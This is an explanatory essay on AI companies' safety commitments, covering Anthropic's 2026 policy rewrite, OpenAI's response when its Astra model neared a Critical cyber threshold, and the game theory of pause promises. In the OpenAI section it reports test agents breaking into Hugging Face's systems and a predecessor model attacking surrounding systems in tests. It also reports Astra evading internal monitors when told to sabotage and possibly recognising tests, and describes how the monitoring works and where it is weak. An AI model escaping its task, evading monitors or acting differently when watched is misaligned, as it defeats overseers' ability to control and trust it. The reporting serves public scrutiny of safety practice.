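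In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its model was low, though it had no proof that the risk was high. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence either way. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

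A cautious rule should lead a company to add safeguards when it is unsure, and this episode is good evidence that an if-then commitment can speed up safety work. But Anthropic could build the safeguards at what it called a reasonable cost, without having to stop anything, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a company would pause.

Karnofsky credits the policy with expanding Anthropic's security effort and with limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it slow to copy out something as large as a model's weights. But he worries that this focus led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

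Anthropic also says the RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. It says the ideas behind these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require such frameworks. But Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

### The February 2026 rewrite

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as Anthropic's public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version.

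For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ greatly for automated AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that neither state-backed hackers nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own.

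Under its own plan, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to analyze them, assess its models' behavior, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish what it finds. It could do all of this and still fall short of the standard it recommends. The company acknowledges that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

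The rewrite did not lower existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But it dropped its promise of stronger security for more capable models, and now includes such security only among its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to look for them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

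That goal was better than the vague ASL-4 standards because it was specific enough for Anthropic to fail. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result, and failing would not have required it to stop training or releasing models. The October roadmap also includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

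The other new requirement is the Risk Report, which must cover Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August devotes more than sixty pages to the danger that models might pursue goals their developers never intended.

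Anthropic can go ahead with a model even if its report finds a high risk. If it wants to do so largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Otherwise, it needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP.

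Anthropic also relies on its staff to object if the public version of a report hides too much. Version 3.0 gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular security clearance. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced this group to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff now get a version with minimal redactions.

### When Anthropic must still delay

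Appendix A of the new policy contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Three hypothetical cases show how these promises work.

Suppose Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that its nearest rival is eight months behind. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic considers two months the smallest significant lead, the required delay would last at most six months. Anthropic would therefore have to finish safeguards that take four months, but if they take a year, it could continue after six months with the work half finished.

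**All the leading developers are safe.** If several rivals have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that each can show it has contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their safeguards and delay for as long as that takes. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if Anthropic were 80 percent sure about each of four rivals, and its doubts about each were independent, it would be only 41 percent sure about all four.

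**The policy does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, even if Anthropic has concluded that its own model is dangerous.** Suppose both companies are two months from a highly capable model, and the rival has weak safeguards. The promise for a clear leader does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead. The promise to match safe competitors does not apply because the rival cannot make a strong safety argument. Appendix A has one other promise, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but Anthropic says there that it will not necessarily delay.

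The table compares these cases with the October 2024 policy, assuming that Anthropic's safeguards are not ready. The case in the last row may be more common than the others.

| Situation | October 2024 policy | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
| All the leading developers are safe | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches the others |
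| A close race with a careless rival | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation | No delay required |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No delay clearly required; Anthropic uses its judgment |

Anthropic needed evidence of a dangerous rival before it could relax its safeguards under the old policy, but Appendix A gives it no duty to delay unless it has evidence about its rivals. The change matters in a software-only takeoff because companies would know little about each other's progress.

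Readers also wondered whether Anthropic could still pause in cases that Appendix A did not cover. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could do so whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and said that version 3.0 had already meant this. It has since delayed a release by six weeks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But a company doesn't need a policy to be free to pause, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a pause that its policy only permits.

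Anthropic's November 2026 announcement to investors, which Zinner examined, made Appendix A more than hypothetical. By counting on future models to meet the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic arguably acknowledged that it will "imminently develop" a highly capable model. That would meet one condition of the promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but OpenAI's own claims about automated research make such evidence unlikely. There is also no public evidence that every leading competitor can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic could therefore cross its most important threshold for a fast takeoff without Appendix A requiring a delay.

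### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In February, Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

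Anthropic had also learned that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had hoped. A model could come so close to a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed it, but Anthropic could still lack evidence that would persuade a government to act. The political climate had turned against safety regulation. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a US research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

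Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting the company's judgment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause, possibly for years, or something equally disruptive. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

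This is the most persuasive part of the case for the rewrite, because it comes from someone who worked on the decisions and who admits a weakness. It is also a strong argument for letting outsiders declare a crossing, as Larkfield did with its panel. The pressure arose because the people who declared a crossing worked for the company that would bear the consequences. Anthropic relieved that pressure by removing the consequences instead.

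Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause would work as a warning. He expects that while the evidence is ambiguous, other people would mostly see it as crying wolf. Williams and Freund disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They argue that people would react much less to a published report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead.

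Karnofsky's view of the race also casts doubt on Appendix A. A promise to be careful if everyone else is careful can help in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would prefer a general pause to a general race but races because it fears that the others will. Karnofsky does not think AI companies are in that situation in 2026, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have to keep its promise to match safe competitors, since the promise lapses if even one company near the front is careless.

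### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replying to a critic who had said that the RSP did not specify when the company would pause. Hubinger said that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member used the same image to describe what the new policy avoids.

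For some critics, this was the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic abandoned that position, people pointed to the RSP as the reason to trust the company.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he meant only that the RSP made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. The idea also allowed for exceptions from the start. In its 2023 proposal, METR suggested that a careful company might continue if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts some of the criticism, writing that it was easy to get the impression of a binding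 commitment to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, under which the chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company doesn't have to publish a change until the day it takes effect, so it could withdraw its commitment to pause without advance notice. That made the commitment a statement of current intentions, and Anthropic's staff had described it to outsiders as much more than that. People who chose to work for Anthropic or support it on that basis have a fair complaint, even if the company broke no rule.

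Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for making promises it could not keep. Mowshowitz preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet change just before a release. He worries more that other companies and governments now have less reason to believe any AI company's safety commitments, including Anthropic's new ones. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments "still have some heft" because they let outsiders check more.

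Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but came to a more positive view. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and honor it, even if that meant falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception when it would otherwise have to pause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency instead, which they preferred. They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

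They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own rules without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

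Williams and Freund also criticized Anthropic for lobbying too little, given its own argument that no company can realistically be careful unless its competitors are too. If that is the obstacle, they reasoned, the remedy is a rule that binds every company, and they found that Anthropic had pushed for such rules less than its argument called for. Three months after the rewrite, Amodei was asking for a law that would let the government block a model's deployment.

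## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its Critical threshold?

Anthropic had already given up its commitment to pause by August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Critical is the upper level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped some of its work, tightened its security and released the model as GPT-6 Astra four weeks later. This is the clearest public example of what a company does when a model reaches one of its tripwires.

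### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower. It could develop the model further only if that risk was high or lower, except for work that made the model safer. If OpenAI expected a model to reach critical risk, it had to have the safeguards ready by the time the model did.

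OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical case much like the one it later faced. In the example, OpenAI's staff discover a better way of prompting models and calculate that a model still in training will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. The company stops training it until safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model reaches that level.

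OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025 and kept only two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It gave examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

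| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks "across all software projects" | It can do the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Developing a Critical model | Allowed if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halted until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level, which it must then apply |
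| Releasing it | Allowed if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test the model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | A lower priority than continuous testing |

The change in the first row made the tripwire easier to trigger, since nobody could show that a model can attack every piece of software. In both versions, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

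Most of the other changes gave OpenAI more room for judgment. In his critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

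Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions do restrict OpenAI, but they weaken as the rival's release becomes more dangerous. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly stronger safeguards to exceed the rival's. It also becomes easier to argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is on sale.

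### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in and the discovery of Astra's abilities came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

OpenAI described its response in three posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The table draws on these posts and the release documents.

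| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case. Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 6 August | Concluded, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
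| 7 August | Announced this, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

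The two-week pause in reinforcement learning seems to have been more a response to the Hugging Face incident than to the threshold. OpenAI wrote in its September post that the pause came after the incident and that it needed the time to harden its training systems. In its August post, it cited both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier the same week, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

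The clearest effect of the threshold itself came on 7 August, when OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Work that met the requirements continued, including some of Astra's training and testing. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. It did not report what share of the work had stopped.

OpenAI did less than its framework appeared to require. It had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, but it halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could argue that the finding was still preliminary, and that it had already specified stricter controls, so work that met them was no longer subject to the halt. But it had written those controls only in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, and on 18 August it was still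 putting them in place.

Outsiders also cannot calculate how much time OpenAI gave up, because it had never announced a release date for Astra. OpenAI said only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The large training run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, but neither post gives the date the hold began. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

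### The new safeguards and their cost

OpenAI isolated the computers on which models run code, cut riskier work off from the internet and encrypted saved copies of Astra. It also began requiring each Astra model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff could use it. A period of restricted use followed.

Monitoring was the most expensive measure. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

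This small rule is closer to a tripwire than anything OpenAI did about Astra as a whole. It sets a deadline, assigns the response to particular teams, and stops the work if nobody is sure what is happening.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a company has 1,000 chips and uses 400 of them to run models that it has to monitor, monitoring takes another 80 chips, or 8 percent of the total. Some accounts made this sound larger, including *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which described it as "a fifth of the machine". Monitoring still takes a substantial amount of computing power, but the company would lose far more by stopping.

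OpenAI also used a lot of computing power to attack its own safeguards. According to the system card, one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or a little over eight days on a thousand such chips. OpenAI counted only the computing power used by the model under attack, so the total was higher.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later. OpenAI accepted that these restrictions would annoy some customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

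A weakness of the monitoring is that it depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which Astra controls better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on Astra not trying to evade them.

Its evidence for that is encouraging. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, and added a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also said readers should consider these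 results alongside signs that Astra can tell when it is being tested.

### Who decided that Astra was safe enough?

OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient after the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. Under the 2025 framework, this group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a deputy then decides. The leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its advice. A committee of the board can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. The group based its recommendation for Astra on an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, partly because the details could help attackers.

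The government had no formal role in the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI also promised on 7 August to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model's abilities.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, its preparedness team ran the tests and sent monthly reports to the company's leaders and board. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, just before Astra came close to the threshold. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

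OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical mainly on the basis of tests by its own staff. They gave the model a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, but no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. The testers then realized that this version lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

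Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results when it tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The framework's first route to Critical requires successful attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two examples of its own, so it could have argued that Astra was still at High.

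OpenAI chose Critical even though the evidence was ambiguous and the label brought stricter duties, which is the best sign that it took the threshold seriously. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The label may have been easier to accept because OpenAI expected to meet those duties within weeks. It probably also did little harm to sales, since OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a new product called GPT-6 Cyber by early November.

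OpenAI had more freedom in deciding whether the safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. Other safeguards backed up the model's refusals, and four outside firms found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. These results suggest real improvement, but OpenAI had never published a standard for Critical models, so nobody could check whether 91.5 percent, or the whole set of safeguards, was enough.

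OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient, four days after it had restarted the large training run. The formal declaration therefore did not stop any work. OpenAI had paused work because of the threshold only at the earlier stage, when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed it. This was cautious and gave the company time to act before it was certain, but it also meant that OpenAI had already decided its response was complete by the time it announced the crossing.

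### Did the rules change?

OpenAI kept the same threshold as Astra approached it. Its August and September posts use the definition of Critical that it published in April 2025, almost sixteen months before the first warning. There is also no sign that it used the clause about careless rivals, and doing so would have required a public announcement.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework to explain what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it had not done so by the time it might have had one. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. Six months later, it had a model that might be Critical, and it had to work out those safeguards while a valuable new model was waiting for release. This is when a company has the strongest reason to settle for safeguards that it can finish quickly, although nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did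 so.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework after all. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, although OpenAI had already replaced the 2023 version. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do. It said it intended to involve outside organizations.

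There was a good reason for the change. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the accident happened below the level at which the framework required safeguards throughout development. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. A threshold helps only if somebody recognizes that a model is close to it, and a model can do serious damage before reaching it.

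OpenAI has since published *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, which explains how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them when staff start using them, and protects against misuse after release. However, it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. If it has not, its rules still require it to halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards, with no public standard for what those safeguards must achieve.

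### From hacking to a takeoff

OpenAI's response in the Astra episode was fast enough for even a three-month takeoff. OpenAI needed a few days of tests to detect the problem, one night to decide that it could not rule out Critical, and about three and a half weeks to put in place safeguards it considered sufficient. The total of roughly four weeks would leave nine to spare in a thirteen-week takeoff. But OpenAI had a head start, because it had begun to tighten its security after the Hugging Face incident.

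Detection would probably take much longer in a takeoff. An attack on a browser either works or fails, and an expert can confirm the result the same day. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and still did not settle whether the company had crossed its threshold.

It would also be harder to respond to a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI could train Astra to refuse hacking requests and still use and sell it for almost everything else. But in a takeoff, the danger comes from AI research itself, which is the work the developer most wants the model to do. The company could run the model on isolated computers and watch it closely, but it could slow the takeoff only by using the model less. OpenAI never had to make that choice with Astra, which it placed below even the High threshold for self-improvement.

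Some of what OpenAI built would still be useful in a takeoff. AI systems would be doing research in the same clusters that OpenAI has now isolated and monitored, so a rule that pauses suspicious activity there within an hour could matter a great deal. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That might help security keep up with faster research, as long as the defending models are trustworthy.

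The framework's rules for Critical self-improvement and for hacking are worded almost identically. Both require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI took this to mean stopping only the work that did not meet its new controls. If it read the self-improvement rule the same way during a takeoff, AI systems could keep improving their successors on any cluster that passed OpenAI's own security checks.

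## Why do commitments weaken when they begin to cost something?

Companies usually make safety promises well before they expect to have to keep them, when promising requires almost no sacrifice. Economists have a general explanation for why such promises tend to weaken later, even if nobody lied.

### Levees and pauses

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan can be the best option when it is announced but not when it is time to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could keep people away by refusing to build levees there, but people know that the government will protect their houses once they are built. So they build, and the government pays for the levees.

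Suppose living on a flood plain is worth $10 million to the people who want to move there. A levee costs $15 million, and without one, floods will do $20 million of damage. Society loses $10 million overall if houses are built without a levee, $5 million if they are built with one, and nothing if the plain stays empty. The government's best plan is to refuse to build a levee and convince everyone that it won't, so that nobody moves there. But once the houses are there, refusing costs $5 million more than building the levee, so a sensible government builds it.

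Kydland and Prescott stressed that their government knows what its policies will do and considers the whole future each time it decides. But refusing to protect homes on a flood plain is useful only while people are still choosing where to live. They concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by picking the best action each time. In the flood plain example, a law against building there would solve the problem.

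A promise to pause has the same structure. The company benefits early, because cautious researchers join it, officials see less need to regulate it and rivals may copy the promise. These benefits depend on people expecting the company to pause later. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company already has the researchers and the goodwill, and only the disadvantages of stopping remain. Leaders who made the promise sincerely in 2023 could then honestly believe in 2026 that pausing would be a mistake.

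Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, also predicts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that promised a pause mainly to look good will drop the promise once it clearly gets in the way. He doubts that any leading AI company, even a well-meaning one, would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

### Rope and wax

The usual remedy is to remove the tempting choice or attach a penalty to it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options, as long as others can see this. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to believe that it will fight. Jon Elster, a social theorist, was more interested in people who protect themselves from their own future weakness. He took the title of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) from the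 story of Ulysses tied to the mast.

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. He also put wax in their ears so they could not hear the song that tempted him. An AI company that can amend its own policy has a commitment but no equivalent of the wax, because the directors who vote on a change hear the same arguments about rivals and revenue as the managers who propose it.

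Karnofsky thinks Ulysses tying himself to the mast is a bad model for a safety policy. He complained that people had come to see any loosening of Anthropic's policy as dishonorable, and he warned that a binding promise can commit a company to something that does little for safety. He has a point, because Ulysses knew from Circe exactly what lay ahead and needed the rope only until the ship had passed the Sirens, whereas Anthropic did not know in 2023 what the danger would look like or how long it would last.

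### Two companies and a pause

Larkfield, the invented company, has a single rival, Hexham. Each must choose to pause or continue. The first number in each cell is Larkfield's payoff, and the second is Hexham's.

| | Hexham pauses | Hexham continues |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Larkfield continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Hexham pauses, Larkfield gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing. If Hexham continues, Larkfield gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Larkfield does better by continuing in either case, and so does Hexham. They both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused. A bare promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so it doesn't change the outcome.

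If continuing carries a penalty above 2, pausing is best whatever the other company does. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or the resignation of half the company's researchers. With a penalty of 2.5, if the other company pauses, continuing yields 2.5 and pausing yields 3. If the other company continues, continuing yields −1.5 and pausing yields 0.

With a smaller penalty of 1.5, continuing alone still yields 3.5, but continuing together yields −0.5. Each company then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so one will probably pause while the other takes the lead.

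The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only Larkfield would lose its researchers, Larkfield pauses while Hexham continues, and Larkfield gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got without any promise. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid this situation when it dropped its commitment.

A penalty that is large enough at first to deter a country from breaking a promise may not stay large enough. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise has to outweigh the gain, which grows with the power of the AI. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once they have that much power.

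Companies face both problems. If the payoff from continuing alone rises from 5 to 10 as a takeoff approaches, the penalty has to exceed 7. Reputational damage probably won't grow to match. It may even matter less, because a company that expects to win within months has little reason to care whether anyone trusts its next promise.

Larkfield could instead say, "I will pause if you do." Hexham would then be choosing between 3 for both pausing and 1 for both continuing, and it would pause. But Larkfield has to be able to tell whether Hexham has stopped. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over a twelve-week pause and Hexham secretly continues. Hexham gets a rate of 5 until Larkfield finds out and resumes work, and 1 after that. If Larkfield finds out at the end of week six, Hexham averages 3, the same as if it had paused. If Larkfield takes longer, Hexham does better by cheating than by pausing.

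In a real takeoff, the limit would be tighter, because a lead gained in the first weeks might keep growing. Even with Anthropic's help, METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate how fast its models were improving. Checking that a training run has stopped may be easier, but a cheating rival will not cooperate with inspectors.

Even perfect verification would not be enough against a rival that prefers to race, as Karnofsky believes some companies close to the front do. In the game, Hexham might get 4 rather than 1 when both continue, because it expects to win. It would then turn down Larkfield's offer, since 4 is more than 3. The penalty would have to exceed 4 to make pausing Hexham's best choice whatever Larkfield does.

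Karnofsky also argues that a company that pauses alone may make a general pause harder to achieve. The company leading the race can propose a general pause most credibly, and its rivals are more likely to agree if they don't think they are about to win.

### What twenty companies promised

The most widely shared commitments come from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed them. Four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the terms, under which each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model "at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, and the terms make no exception here for companies with careless rivals.

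Publishing a framework was the easy part of the promise, and companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to do so. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of their commitments. More companies published frameworks later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty companies as having one by late 2025. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing.

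Even the easy part got only a 60 percent response. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary commitments, including more expensive ones. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights. This roughly fits the idea that cost drives compliance, since watermarks are much cheaper than protection against spies. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so some may have done more than outsiders could see.

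The frameworks vary widely in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent for a version of its policy that predates the 2026 rewrite, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

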